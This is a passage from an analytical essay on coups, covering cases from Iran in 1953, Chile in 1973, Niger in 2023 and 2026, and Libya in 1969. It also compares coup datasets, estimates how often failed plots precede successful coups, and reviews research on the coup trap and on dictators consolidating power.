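### A narrow response in Iran

Mohammad Mosaddegh, Iran's prime minister, had nationalised the British-owned oil industry in 1951. The CIA and British intelligence planned to replace him with General Fazlollah Zahedi. The Shah would sign decrees dismissing Mosaddegh and appointing Zahedi. Soldiers would deliver the decrees at night while others arrested ministers and cut telephone lines.

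*The Collapse Narrative* (2019) reports that historians broadly agree about how the coup took place, partly because the New York Times published a secret CIA history of it in 2000. Donald Wilber, a CIA officer, finished that history, *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (1969), in March 1954. He had helped plan the operation, so he had a motive to blame its troubles on the Iranians who carried it out.

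Wilber's chapter on the failed night, the CIA's *The First Try, Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran*, blames the leak on an Iranian officer's indiscretion and on a delay. The plotters had planned to act on August 14, 1953, but postponed by a day, and the CIA's people in Tehran learned of the change only that evening. The Shah had signed the decrees on August 13, and the Iran Chamber Society says word of his support then spread quickly among Zahedi's officers. One of them talked, and his remarks reached Mosaddegh. MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000) notes that Wilber never explained the betrayal further, although he recorded that the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, also knew of the plot in advance.

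General Taghi Riahi, Mosaddegh's chief of staff, said he had all the details of the plot by five in the afternoon on August 15. He then stayed at home for three hours. He ordered an armoured brigade to be ready at eleven, and at that hour he sent his deputy to the Imperial Guard's barracks, where Colonel Nematollah Nassiri, one of the plotters, arrested the deputy. Half an hour later soldiers arrived at Riahi's house, found that he had left for headquarters, and took away two politicians staying there. Another group seized the foreign minister.

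Riahi still won, because he got troops to the likely targets before midnight. The leak also split the plotters. Officers who knew Riahi had been alerted did nothing, while the rest carried out their orders. Nassiri took the dismissal decree to Mosaddegh's house, where the guards arrested him. He reportedly blamed two trucks of soldiers for arriving two minutes late. The general who was to be Zahedi's chief of staff approached army headquarters, saw tanks outside and hurried to tell Zahedi to flee, but Zahedi laughed at him. By about 2:30 in the morning the plotters had given up.

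Wilber thought the plan "still might have succeeded in spite of this advance warning" if the participants had been more competent and decisive. This explanation is convenient for the CIA, but the timeline supports it. Riahi had six hours' notice before the plotters began making arrests, and they still captured his deputy and the foreign minister.

#### Four days later

Mosaddegh made dozens of arrests, and the Shah fled the country. On August 18 CIA headquarters, which had sponsored the coup, thought it had failed and cabled its station in Iran that operations against Mosaddegh "should be discontinued", according to Foreign Policy's *64 Years Later, CIA Finally Releases Details of Iranian Coup*.

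But Zahedi was in hiding and still had the Shah's decree appointing him prime minister, and his supporters circulated copies. Many Iranians therefore learned that the Shah had dismissed Mosaddegh and that Mosaddegh had stayed on. A document published by the National Security Archive describes crowds of Tudeh members and other government supporters pulling down statues of the Shah and his father on August 17, while pro-government newspapers called for a republic. These events probably frightened people who disliked Mosaddegh but would not have joined a coup against him.

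On August 18 Mosaddegh told the police to clear the streets of demonstrators. Most of them opposed the Shah, and few came out the next day to defend the government. On August 19 crowds hostile to Mosaddegh filled Tehran, and soldiers with tanks joined them. Mosaddegh had just put the police under General Mohammad Daftary, a relative who sympathized with Zahedi. By nightfall Mosaddegh had fled his house and an estimated 300 people were dead, according to the Roosevelt Institute for American Studies.

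Who organised the second attempt is still disputed. Wilber called the crowds "partially spontaneous" and credited CIA agents with helping to start them, but MERIP notes that he did not explain how anyone organised them. The former Iranian diplomat Darioush Bayandor argues, in a book reviewed by The Washington Times (2010), that the CIA's operation failed midway and that Iranian officers opposed to Mosaddegh then stepped in. If he is right, some of the people who brought Zahedi to power as prime minister on August 19 were not part of the plot that Mosaddegh had just defeated.

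Mosaddegh arrested people who had acted on the night of August 15, but General Zahedi remained in hiding, and the arrests did nothing about the decree or the wider discontent in the army. Mosaddegh might have stayed in power if he had caught Zahedi, though on Bayandor's account even that might not have been enough.

### Chile, where a loyal general led the coup

In late June 1973, Chile's army found a plot in an armoured regiment in Santiago and arrested a captain. On June 28 the commander of the Santiago garrison announced that the army had foiled a revolt. The next morning the regiment's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roberto Souper, who was about to lose his post, led tanks and trucks of soldiers to La Moneda, the presidential palace, and opened fire.

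The attack was badly executed. The column reportedly stopped at red lights, and one tank filled up at a petrol station. General Carlos Prats, the army's commander-in-chief, walked up to the tanks with a submachine gun and persuaded several crews to surrender. About 20 people died. Augusto Pinochet, the chief of the army's general staff, was among the officers who brought troops to defend the palace.

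President Salvador Allende understood that the danger extended beyond one regiment. He asked Congress for emergency powers, but the opposition majority refused. In August he made Prats defence minister, hoping to tie the army to the government. Meanwhile the navy arrested sailors who had been warning left-wing politicians that their officers were plotting, so in Chile, as in Turkey, it was more dangerous to report a plot than to join one.

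Prats was the main obstacle to a coup, and other officers worked to remove him. On August 21 officers' wives demonstrated outside his house, and most of his generals then declined to sign a statement supporting him. He resigned two days later and recommended that Pinochet, who had been loyal in June, succeed him. Prats later recalled telling Allende that if Prats stayed, Allende would have to retire a dozen or more generals, which would start a civil war.

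On September 11, 74 days after Souper's attack, the armed forces bombed La Moneda and Allende died inside. Pinochet became head of the junta. Allende reportedly worried that morning, before he knew who was behind the coup, that the rebels had taken "poor Pinochet" prisoner.

Pinochet later claimed that he had long planned the coup. Other conspirators remembered him as a late recruit who committed only two days before it. If they were right, he was not pretending to be loyal in June, so no test of his loyalty then would have exposed him.

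The June attack may also have helped the September plotters, because it showed them how the government's supporters would respond (they occupied factories but had few weapons) and which officers would defend Allende.

### Niger, where the guard changed sides

Niger had several warnings before its 2023 coup. In December 2015 President Mahamadou Issoufou's government said it had foiled a plot to seize power using aircraft. *Nine soldiers jailed between five and 15 years in Niger* (Africanews, 2018) reports that a court jailed nine soldiers, including a general sentenced to 15 years, and acquitted three other defendants. *Niger coup mastermind declares himself leader* (The Star, 2023) adds that the plot had also been linked to Abdourahmane Tchiani, the commander of the presidential guard, who denied it in court and went on to lead the 2023 coup. Issoufou kept Tchiani in his post and promoted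 him to general in 2018. That decision was not necessarily careless, because the accusation may have been false.

In March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum took office as president of Niger, members of the air force tried to capture the presidential palace. Janes reported that the presidential guard defeated them in a firefight. About 60 people went on trial. According to VOA's *Niger Jails Coup Accused*, the court sentenced the five men it considered the leaders to 20 years each and a former army chief of staff to four, and acquitted about half the defendants for lack of evidence.

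This was a reasonable response to the people who attacked the palace in 2021. The government tracked down the alleged mastermind in Benin, and its court tried to separate the guilty from the innocent. But Bazoum now owed his safety to Tchiani, who had commanded the guard since 2011. VOA also credited him with stopping another attempt in 2022. A government official said that Tchiani, on Issoufou's orders, had turned the guard into a "powerful machine" with sophisticated weapons.

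Bazoum tried to reduce the danger. *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), an article in ADF, a US military magazine about African armed forces, reports that he cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700 and had begun to examine its budget. In April 2023 he dismissed the armed forces' chief of staff, General Salifou Mody. By July there were rumours that he would force Tchiani to retire, and a source told Africa Confidential that the government was due to discuss the matter on July 27 (*A coup foretold but not averted*, 2023).

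Tchiani detained Bazoum on July 26. Rumours of a coup had circulated in Niamey, the capital, for months, but they were little help when the president's own guards surrounded his house. Tchiani had few supporters at first. Troops loyal to Bazoum protected the national television station, and others headed for the capital. In an account quoted by Janes, a government adviser put the balance of power on the morning of July 27 at "50–50", but by then officers from several units had announced that the military was taking power. The armed forces' leaders endorsed the announcement, saying they wanted to avoid fighting between their own troops. An adviser to Bazoum said that Mody, whom the president had dismissed three months earlier, played a key role in winning the army over.

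We can't be sure why Tchiani acted. BBC's *Niger's coup leader General Tchiani* (2023) describes distant relations between Tchiani and Bazoum, and perhaps some accumulated resentment. The planned retirement is the simplest explanation, and it fits the date. If it is correct, Bazoum's attempt to protect himself from the guard provoked the coup.

#### The attempt of August 2026

Tchiani in turn faced a revolt on August 28 and 29, 2026. Soldiers, most of them young, took hostages at an air base in Niamey and fired at sensitive sites. *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (Associated Press, 2026) described nearly 24 hours of unrest. The presidential guard struggled to retake the base until Russia's Africa Corps, a military force allied with the junta, attacked by ground and air. The Associated Press reported in September that dozens of mutineers were killed or arrested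 and that three guards were killed.

Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, writes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that in 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit had already mutinied over shortages and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Tchiani had justified his own coup by saying that Bazoum was losing to jihadist insurgents, but the insurgency got worse under the junta. Junior soldiers did most of the fighting and had little influence over how the junta ran the war.

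A French-language report on the purge that followed, allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), cites an opponent of the regime who said that about 40 officers and non-commissioned officers were in custody. It traces the revolt to a special forces battalion that the junta had created after 2023 to fight the insurgents. That battalion may therefore have become a threat to the junta, much as the guard that Issoufou strengthened overthrew his successor.

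It is less certain whether this was an attempted coup. Powell and Thyne provisionally counted it as one, but three days after the shooting, Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) cautioned that the public evidence showed an armed mutiny against several strategic sites but not yet an organised plan to take power.

The revolt failed. Tchiani was still signing decrees in mid-November, according to The Rio Times' *Niger's Junta Names New Police Chief* (2026). His response has been broader than Bazoum's was in 2021. On September 11 he replaced the head of the armed forces, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, and then placed him under house arrest. Africa Intelligence's *Niger • Dismissed former chief of staff General Barmou put under surveillance* (2026) reported, however, that nobody regarded Barmou as an instigator. A former defence minister spent more than two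 months in custody without seeing a judge, according to allAfrica. These measures may prevent another revolt, or they may convince officers who had nothing to do with this one that loyalty will not protect them.

### The five cases compared

| Country | From warning to coup | Same plotters? | Government response | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | About 2½ years | Same network, mostly different leaders | Tried the suspects, acquitted them and jailed the informer | Nobody found the rest of the network |
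| South Korea | About 8 months from the officers' protest, 4 days from the abandoned May 12 date | Yes | Discharged two officers; the prime minister asked the army chief about the rumours | The army chief dismissed them and later joined the junta |
| Iran | 4 days | Largely, though the role of other officers is disputed | Dozens of arrests | Zahedi stayed free and kept the Shah's decree |
| Chile | 74 days | No, apart from some contacts | Arrested the rebels and put the army commander in the cabinet | The commander lost his generals' support, and his successor led the coup |
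| Niger | 2 years 4 months | No | Jailed the leaders and later cut the presidential guard | The guard's commander led the coup |

Only Pinochet and Tchiani helped put down one attempt and then led the next. Chang Do-young comes close, since he sent at least some men to stop Park and headed the junta afterwards. But in all five countries, somebody whose job was to protect the government helped overthrow it, including the commander of the presidential guard in Turkey and the new head of the police in Iran. A coup by definition comes from inside the state, so a government that asks its army to investigate the army will often be asking a plotter or somebody who could become one.

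Disbelief is the easiest of the three failures to fix, at least in principle. Menderes and Chang Myon could have had someone outside the suspects' chain of command investigate the reports, and moved the suspects away from the capital without convicting them. Turkey should have protected Kuşçu instead of imprisoning him.

A narrow response is harder to correct because a broad one is also dangerous, and the men who most need removing are often those who can do the most damage before they go. Allende could have retired a dozen generals in July, but Prats thought that would start a war. Men who expect to be removed also have a reason to act before it happens. Souper attacked when he was about to lose his regiment, and Tchiani moved a day before the government was reportedly due to discuss his job.

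Better warning does not help much when the threat comes from the force meant to defend the government. Issoufou wanted a guard strong enough to defeat any coup, but such a guard could also carry one out. Splitting the guard's job between rival forces makes it harder for one commander to seize power, but it may also slow their response when someone else attacks the government.

All five of these governments fell, so these cases can't show how often warnings fail. The warnings still had some value. Iran's government defeated the first attempt because it had been warned, and the officers jailed for attacking Niger's palace in 2021 were not the ones who later deposed Bazoum.

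### Libya in 1969

Muammar Gaddafi, a 27-year-old junior officer, took power in Libya on September 1, 1969, with no earlier failed rising. King Idris was abroad for medical treatment, and Gaddafi's group captured Tripoli and Benghazi within hours, with very little bloodshed.

The coup was not a complete surprise, though. The security services reportedly had some information about Gaddafi, and British officers who trained the army had identified him as a troublemaker. By most accounts the group had planned to act in March but called it off because the famous Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum was giving a concert that night, and many of the people they wanted to arrest would be there. They also abandoned at least one later date.

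The court was more worried about Colonel Abdul Aziz Shalhi, whose family was close to the king. Many people expected him to stage a coup. When the radio announced a revolution without naming its leaders, some Libyans assumed he had led it, but Gaddafi's men had arrested him.

Libya therefore counts as a success that had warnings but no public failure before it. The officials who were warned about Gaddafi had only reports to go on, and a junior officer must have looked much less dangerous than a well-connected colonel. After Souper's tank rising in Santiago, no one there could doubt that part of the army was willing to attack the president, but nothing like that had happened in Tripoli.

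## How many plots are exposed, fail or succeed

Political scientists have compiled lists of coups that we can use to estimate how often plots fail. The lists mostly match on successful coups, match less on failed ones, and differ widely on plots stopped in time.

### How researchers compile the lists

For *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, which gave them 2,141 possible coups. After matching entries that lacked exact dates, they had 1,259 left to check. Two or more of the earlier datasets agreed on the date and outcome of 377. Powell and Thyne searched newspaper archives for the other 882 and accepted 73 of them.

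Many of the earlier researchers were counting something broader, so they had not necessarily made mistakes. In 167 of the rejected cases, nobody had openly tried to take power, and most of these were plots or rumours. In another 153, rebels outside the government had been fighting it. But in 171 cases, Powell and Thyne found no evidence of any event. They attributed a handful of these to data-entry errors and suspected that others came from sources they could not reach, such as newspapers in languages they did not read.

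Researchers also disagree about who can stage a coup. Patrick McGowan's *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003), which covers the 48 independent states of sub-Saharan Africa, counts only action by soldiers, security forces or police. Powell and Thyne include civilians in the government, and give the example of Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose attempt in 1962 failed because he could not win over the army.

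Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, a list from the US research organisation Center for Systemic Peace, classify Dia's case differently again. Their entry for Senegal in December 1962 lists President Léopold Sédar Senghor, whom Dia had supposedly tried to overthrow, as subverting the constitution from office.

The datasets also disagree about Honduras, where soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya in June 2009. Powell and Thyne count this as a coup, while Marshall and Marshall classify it as a forced resignation, noting that Congress then followed the constitutional procedure for replacing him. Marshall and Marshall also require a new leader to exercise power for a month before they call a coup successful, whereas Powell and Thyne require a week. A coup whose leader lost power after two weeks would therefore count as successful only in Powell and Thyne's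 data.

The Cline Center has the broadest definition of the four. It includes attempts by rebels and by sitting leaders, and it classifies the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, as both a coup attempt by dissidents and a coup attempt by the president. Since 2020 it has required at least two sources for every event.

How each dataset treats plots matters most here. Powell and Thyne leave them out, the Cline Center puts them in one category, and Marshall and Marshall separate plots that a government discovered from plots that it merely alleged. The line between a plot and an attempt can also be a matter of judgement. In 2024, for example, the Cline Center reclassified an event in Brazil in December 2022, during Bolsonaro's last weeks as president, from an attempt to a conspiracy.

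### The counts

The current version (2.2.2) of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. McGowan's African list is much smaller, but he searched specifically for plots. He did so again for *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004*, which covers 16 states and largely overlaps with the earlier list.

| List | Succeeded | Failed | Plots | Plots as a share of all events | Share of attempts that succeeded |
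|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center, world, 1945 to early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 24% | 54% |
| Powell and Thyne, world, 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | Not counted | | 50% |
| McGowan, sub-Saharan Africa, 1956–2001 | 80 | 108 | 139 | 43% | 43% |
| McGowan, West Africa, 1955–2004 | 44 | 43 | At least 82 | 49% | 51% |

On every list, roughly half of the coups that reached open action succeeded. The share of plots that ended before any open action varies much more, from about a quarter in the Cline Center's data to nearly half in West Africa.

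Researchers classify a plot by how it ended, so the 281 conspiracies are those that somebody stopped. They count a plot that leaked but still succeeded as a successful coup, without recording the leak. The takeovers by Park and Gaddafi, for example, are listed as successful coups despite the warnings that came before them. The share of plots that leaked must therefore be higher than the share that were stopped, but we can't tell from these lists how much higher.

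### Plots nobody heard about

Plots that the conspirators dropped are missing from all these lists, but occasionally a later event brings one to light. In April 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard of Haiti's Coast Guard had three ships shell the presidential palace. Hardly anyone joined him, and he sailed to the American naval base at Guantánamo with 118 crewmen. According to a White House assessment from the time, quoted in a coup-data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), he had been involved the previous summer in planning to take control of the government after President François Duvalier had a heart attack. If Cayard had stayed in port in 1970, probably only a few American officials and his fellow officers would have known about those plans.

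Governments hide plots too. A president who has arrested six colonels for plotting may announce that they have retired, because a public trial would reveal that part of the army wants to remove him.

Powell and Thyne worried, more practically, that large news organisations often ignore plots as too mundane. The New York Times supplied 77% of the sources they list. To test whether this had biased their data, they looked at events that earlier researchers had recorded but they could not verify. These were somewhat more common in regions with fewer Western reporters, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring about open coups, which they were studying, but the test can't detect plots that none of the 14 earlier teams had heard of.

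### Plots that governments invented

Other recorded plots never existed. A ruler who announces that he has foiled a coup can arrest his rivals, declare an emergency and present himself as the nation's protector. Powell and Thyne exclude plots altogether, partly because some were, in the words of the political scientist Harvey Kebschull, "deliberately contrived nonsense". Marshall and Marshall include them but warn that authorities often use allegations of a plot to justify repressing opposition leaders. Their figures for both kinds of plot come from announcements by government officials, so the source is usually the government that was supposedly targeted, and it may be lying.

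Even open coup attempts can be fake. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* reviews each of Powell and Thyne's failed coups in dictatorships between 1970 and 2006. It marks an attempt as possibly staged if the leader was the only source of evidence for it and his opponents accused him of arranging it to get rid of rivals. It also has categories for cases judged to be mere plots, and for events that did not happen or happened in a different country.

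Requiring two sources does not solve this problem, because if an interior minister holds a press conference, two news agencies will report it.

### The effect of looking harder

The size of each category also depends on how hard researchers look, and the Cline Center's revisions roughly measure this effect. In early 2024, version 2.1.3 of its dataset contained exactly 1,000 events. The table compares that version with the current one, two years later.

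| | Version 2.1.3 | Version 2.2.2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 443 | 472 | 7% |
| Failed | 352 | 408 | 16% |
| Plots | 205 | 281 | 37% |

Some of the growth is due to new coups, since the earlier version stopped at the end of 2023, but most of it came from searching old records. According to the Cline Center's release notes, 66 of the 161 additions came from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, 47 came from Colpus, another coup dataset, and only 48 came from the regular annual reviews. Even if all 48 were plots, more than 20 of the added plots must have come from the other two sources.

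Almost half of the events the Cline Center added were plots, and fewer than one in five were successful coups. We should expect roughly this pattern if researchers found nearly all the successful coups long ago and are still finding failed attempts and plots. Similarly, Marshall and Marshall are confident that their own data include every successful coup, think their coverage of failed attempts is good, and call their coverage of plots more questionable.

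McGowan's figures also fit this pattern. Powell and Thyne found 169 coup attempts in Africa between 1950 and 2010, of which 51.5% succeeded (about 87 successes and 82 failures). McGowan covered a period 15 years shorter and found a similar number of successes, 80, but many more failures, 108. Part of the difference comes from his looser rules. Powell and Thyne checked 199 events from a later version of his data and rejected 45. They rejected about a quarter of those 45 because nobody had openly tried to take power, and several because they saw only an assassination attempt.

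If McGowan's ratio of plots to attempts held worldwide, the Cline Center's 880 attempts would correspond to about 650 plots, more than twice the number it lists. We shouldn't treat 650 as a correction, because Africa might really have more plots per attempt than other regions, or its governments might invent more of them. But it seems more likely that the worldwide list is missing hundreds of plots than that Africa has twice as many plots per attempt as other regions.

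### A first estimate of how often a warning comes first

These counts allow a simple estimate of how likely a failure is to come before any success, the first claim in the hopeful argument. The estimate models events as random draws from the Cline Center's list, continuing until the first success. Of the 1,161 events on the list, 472 are successes, so each draw has a 0.41 chance of being a success. The model assumes that the draws are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the next.

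A success comes first with no warning only if it is the very first draw. The chance of a warning, in the form of at least one failed attempt or exposed plot, is therefore

1 − 0.41 = 0.59

On these assumptions, about six in ten countries that suffer a successful coup would first have had a failed coup or an exposed plot. Countries would average about 1.4 such warnings before the first success (0.59 divided by 0.41).

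The chance of a warning depends heavily on whether plots count as well as open attempts. If only open attempts count, it falls to 46%, because 408 of the 880 attempts failed. In McGowan's figures for sub-Saharan Africa, the chance is 76% with plots and 57% without them.

Errors in counting plots could move the Cline Center's 59% estimate in either direction. It would fall to 56% if a third of the 281 plots were inventions, and rise to 69% if there were really 650 plots. Plots that the conspirators dropped in secret do not affect the estimate, because they gave no one any warning. They do lower the odds of success for an officer who has just begun to conspire. If there were one secret, abandoned plot for every event on the Cline Center's list, only about 20% of all conspiracies would end with the conspirators taking power.

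Getting the number of plots right would therefore not change the picture much. The assumption of independence is a much bigger problem.

### Why the draws are not independent

Countries differ in how likely their coups are to succeed, and this can make the simple method's estimate very inaccurate. In an extreme, invented example, five countries each have three failed coups and no successful one, while five others each have one successful coup and no other attempts. Together they have 15 failures and 5 successes, so the simple method puts the chance of a warning at 75%. But none of the five successful coups came after a failure, because all the failures were in the other countries.

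The real figures are less extreme but show the same pattern. In a tabulation of Powell and Thyne's data up to 2023, Haiti had 13 coup attempts, of which 9 succeeded, and Syria and Thailand each had 12, of which 8 succeeded. Argentina had 20 attempts and only 7 successes, and Venezuela had 13 attempts and none. If every coup had an even chance of success, all 13 attempts in a country would fail about once in 8,000 times. Venezuela's record is less surprising because we picked it as the most extreme on the list, but only five countries have had 13 or more attempts, so luck is still a poor explanation for it.

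Success rates also change over time. Wilson Quarterly's *King Coup*, a summary of McGowan's article, gives 21 successes and 41 failures in sub-Saharan Africa from 1985 to 2001, or 34%. Subtracting these from his totals leaves 59 successes and 67 failures before 1985, or 47%. The trend later reversed in the worldwide data, where Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. A government that used the average for the whole period to judge its chances of surviving a coup attempt would have been too pessimistic in the 1990s and too optimistic a few years later.

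Coups also tend to follow other coups. McGowan concluded that a successful coup often leads to more because it splits the army into factions. Of the 48 countries he studied, 18 had more than one successful coup, and Nigeria, Benin and Burkina Faso had six each. When officers in Burkina Faso overthrew Thomas Sankara in 1987, after several earlier coups, nobody in the government can have thought the army was harmless. This clustering complicates the estimate because many of the warnings in a country like that come after the first successful coup, too late to help anyone who wants to prevent even one takeover.

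The count can also depend on how researchers divide a conspiracy into events. Powell and Thyne list two coups in Congo-Brazzaville in August 1968. The *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* appendix treats both as parts of a single struggle, in which the army deposed the president on August 3, reinstated him a day later and forced him out in early September. In South Korea, Park's officers called off two planned dates for their coup before they took power. A researcher could record this as two exposed or abandoned plots and a success, or as a success alone, and only the first choice would count the case as having a warning.

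The simple estimate also sets no limit on the time between a warning and a coup. A plot in 1951 counts as a warning of a coup in 1989, though by then the plotters, the president and perhaps the whole officer corps have changed. The estimate also assumes that every country keeps having coups until one succeeds. Many stop long before that, and including their failures makes the estimate overstate how often warnings came before successful coups.

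A better method would start with each country's first successful coup and look back over a fixed period, perhaps five years, for failed attempts and exposed plots. The Cline Center's data would make this fairly easy, though the answer would still depend on the plots missing from the data. Researchers would also need to repeat the count when the lists change. At the end of August 2026, Powell announced that larger updates would soon bring "substantial revisions" to his and Thyne's data.

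Until someone does that work properly, the 59% figure is mainly useful for checking stronger claims. These counts give little support to the claim that a failure nearly always comes first, or that one hardly ever does. Even on McGowan's figures, which include the most plots, about a quarter of first successes would have no recorded warning.

### Venezuela's missing success

The tabulation lists 13 coup attempts in Venezuela since 1950, none of them successful. Its start date and definitions partly explain the absence of successes. The list misses the overthrow of President Rómulo Gallegos by 13 months. Soldiers removed him on November 24, 1948, and a junta took control the next day, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Venezuela (1913-present)*.

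The dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled Venezuela in January 1958, well within the period, after violent demonstrations backed by dissident members of the armed forces. Marshall and Marshall don't call this a coup either, and list it as a forced resignation. That is defensible, since the crowds played a large part, but a researcher who gave more weight to the soldiers could have counted it as Venezuela's one successful coup.

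A more serious omission is that coup data don't record when the leader of a failed coup later gains power by other means. Sylvia and Danopoulos, in *The Chávez phenomenon*, count two failed coups in 1992 among the shocks that undermined Venezuela's political system. Coup data list the February attempt as a failure, although its leader, Hugo Chávez, later came to power through an election.

The dataset rightly excludes Chávez's election, because it is meant for studying coups. But someone using it to judge whether a failed plotter is still dangerous would not see that one later came to power in Venezuela. Chávez next appears in the data as the target of a coup in April 2002. Opponents in the army and business removed him for about two days, which was too short for the coup to count as a success.

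## What happens after a failed coup

The last step of the hopeful argument depends on whether a failed coup makes a later success more or less likely. Coup lists record how each attempt ended but not what it led to, so we need other studies to answer this question.

Studies of coup risk find that a country with a recent coup is more likely to have another, while studies of rulers find that a dictator who survives a coup tends to gain power. Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the studies count different events.

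### The coup trap

Coups tend to follow earlier coups, a pattern political scientists call the coup trap. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) estimated the chance that a coup would overthrow the government in 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poverty raised that chance, and so did an earlier coup, even after the paper allowed for the possibility that poverty and coups cause each other. It found little evidence that coups slow economic growth, so the trap doesn't seem to work by making countries poorer.

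Londregan and Poole's result covers only successful coups. According to Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, they deliberately ignored failed attempts because they thought there was no such thing as "half a coup". Brosio (2025), in *The Coup Trap*, likewise describes the trap as repeated successful coups. She also cites a 2003 study by Belkin and Schofer for the finding that a history of coups makes new ones much more likely, but her wording doesn't make clear whether that history includes failed coups.

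*Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project at the London School of Economics, covers 150 countries over four decades. A coup in the past five years was associated with a roughly 10-percentage-point higher predicted risk of another. The army's existing influence over the government was a far stronger predictor.

The study most relevant to failures is *Coup Traps*, a draft paper on Africa by Collier and Hoeffler (2005), which uses McGowan's records from 1960 onwards. It counts foiled plots, failed attempts and successful coups all as plots, since every attempt starts as one, and estimates the risk of a new plot in periods of 73 days. The average country had a 10.4% chance of a plot in any year. Doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk by 62.7%, while doubling income per person cut it by only 14.3%. A country with a 10% risk two years after a plot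 would therefore have a risk of under 4% after two more years without one.

About three-quarters of the events counted were failed attempts or foiled plots, so the trap is probably not limited to successful coups. But the estimate pools these events with successful coups, so we can't tell from it how much a failed attempt matters on its own.

### Cause or symptom

One explanation of the trap is that each coup helps cause the next. Collier and Hoeffler argue that an army's belief that the government is legitimate is usually what restrains it. Officers who take power by force destroy that restraint, because any argument that justifies their coup also justifies the next one.

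The other explanation is that some countries have lasting weaknesses that keep producing coups. Brosio mentions economic development and competitive elections as conditions that affect the risk, which remains until they change. One coup can then seem to make another more likely even if it has no effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 fragile countries each have a 30% chance of a coup every year and 90 stable ones have a 1% chance. Countries that had a coup last year would have about a 23% chance of another this year, and all the others about 3%. A researcher who couldn't see which countries were fragile might conclude that a coup multiplies the risk by seven or eight.

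Researchers try to avoid this mistake by comparing countries with similar incomes, growth rates and so on. That helps, but nobody has a good yearly measure of how bitterly a country's officers are divided.

Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for failed coups. The legitimacy argument applies to governments that came to power through a coup, and a failed coup leaves the old government in place with the same claim to office as before. If a lack of legitimacy causes the trap, defeating the first coup should keep the country out of it. If lasting weakness causes it, a failed coup is a sign that the country is prone to coups, even though the attempt hasn't made anything worse, and arresting the plotters will not remove the weakness.

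### How rulers respond

*The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, examines whether dictators concentrate power after surviving a coup. It covers 139 failed coups, using data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. The paper scores personalism, the degree to which a dictator controls the state himself rather than sharing power with his allies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines eight indicators. Four concern the security forces, such as whether the dictator has created a paramilitary force loyal only to him and whether he promotes officers for loyalty. The other four concern the ruling party and appointments to high office.

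| Comparison | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| Average year without a coup attempt | 0.009 |
| Average year in which the ruler survives a failed coup | 0.06 |
| Same ruler, within three years before and after a failed coup | About 0.07 |
| Same ruler, over his whole time in power | About 0.05 |
| Survivors of failed coups against a matched group, after 12 months | 0.06 |

If the score were a plain average of eight yes-or-no questions, a rise of 0.06 would mean that about half of the rulers gained one more "yes". That is a large change for one year, though not a transformation. The estimate for a ruler's whole time in power is weaker, and chance could explain it.

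The matched comparison by Timoneda and colleagues covered 23 rulers who had survived a failed coup and 39 who had faced a successful coup but never a failed one. They weighted the 39 so that the two groups' scores had followed similar paths beforehand. The two groups had probably been in similar danger, because luck partly decides whether a coup succeeds.

Most of the rise came from control over the security forces, and the score still rose with purges left out. Failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars had no similar effect, so not every violent threat produces this rise. A failed coup seems to be different because it comes from inside the regime.

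Timoneda and colleagues followed each ruler for three years before and after a failed coup, so their matched comparison excludes any failed coup with a successful one in that period. This was sensible for measuring how rulers accumulate power, but it is a serious limitation for our purposes because it removes the failures we most want to know about. For example, it would exclude the mutiny that Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led in Ghana in May 1979. The military government arrested him, but within weeks other soldiers had freed him and brought him to power. The study is therefore good evidence of what dictators do after a failed coup if they stay in power long enough, but it can't be used to estimate how often they stay in power that long.

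### Gaddafi after 1975

Muammar Gaddafi is one of Timoneda and colleagues' main examples. After his 1969 coup, he ruled Libya as chairman of a 12-officer Revolutionary Command Council, and for several years he gave power away. In 1972 he let another council member, Major Jallud, become prime minister. In 1974 he gave up his remaining administrative duties to work on revolutionary theory, though he stayed commander-in-chief.

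In 1975 a faction of the council and several army officers organised a coup against Gaddafi, which failed. He purged the council and cut it from 12 members to five, and by 1977 it no longer existed. He also sidelined the ruling party. The army stopped recruiting on professional and technical merit, and members of his tribe, and later his family, moved into sensitive posts. His personalism score rose by 62%.

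People kept trying to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi after earlier attempts failed. In August 1980 an air force unit at Tobruk revolted, and he needed East German military advisers to defeat it. He then armed "revolutionary committees" as a counterweight to the army and created several overlapping paramilitary forces, including a brigade led by one of his sons. Another coup failed in October 1993, this time involving members of the Warfalla, a tribe that had been his ally. From then on he trusted only one guard force to protect the regime.

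No coup removed Gaddafi, who fell in a civil war in 2011, 36 years after the first of these attempts. This is about the best outcome for a defender in the record, yet he still faced two more coup attempts and might have lost to one of them without foreign help. If the Tobruk revolt had succeeded, historians would probably describe 1975 as a warning that he failed to act on properly.

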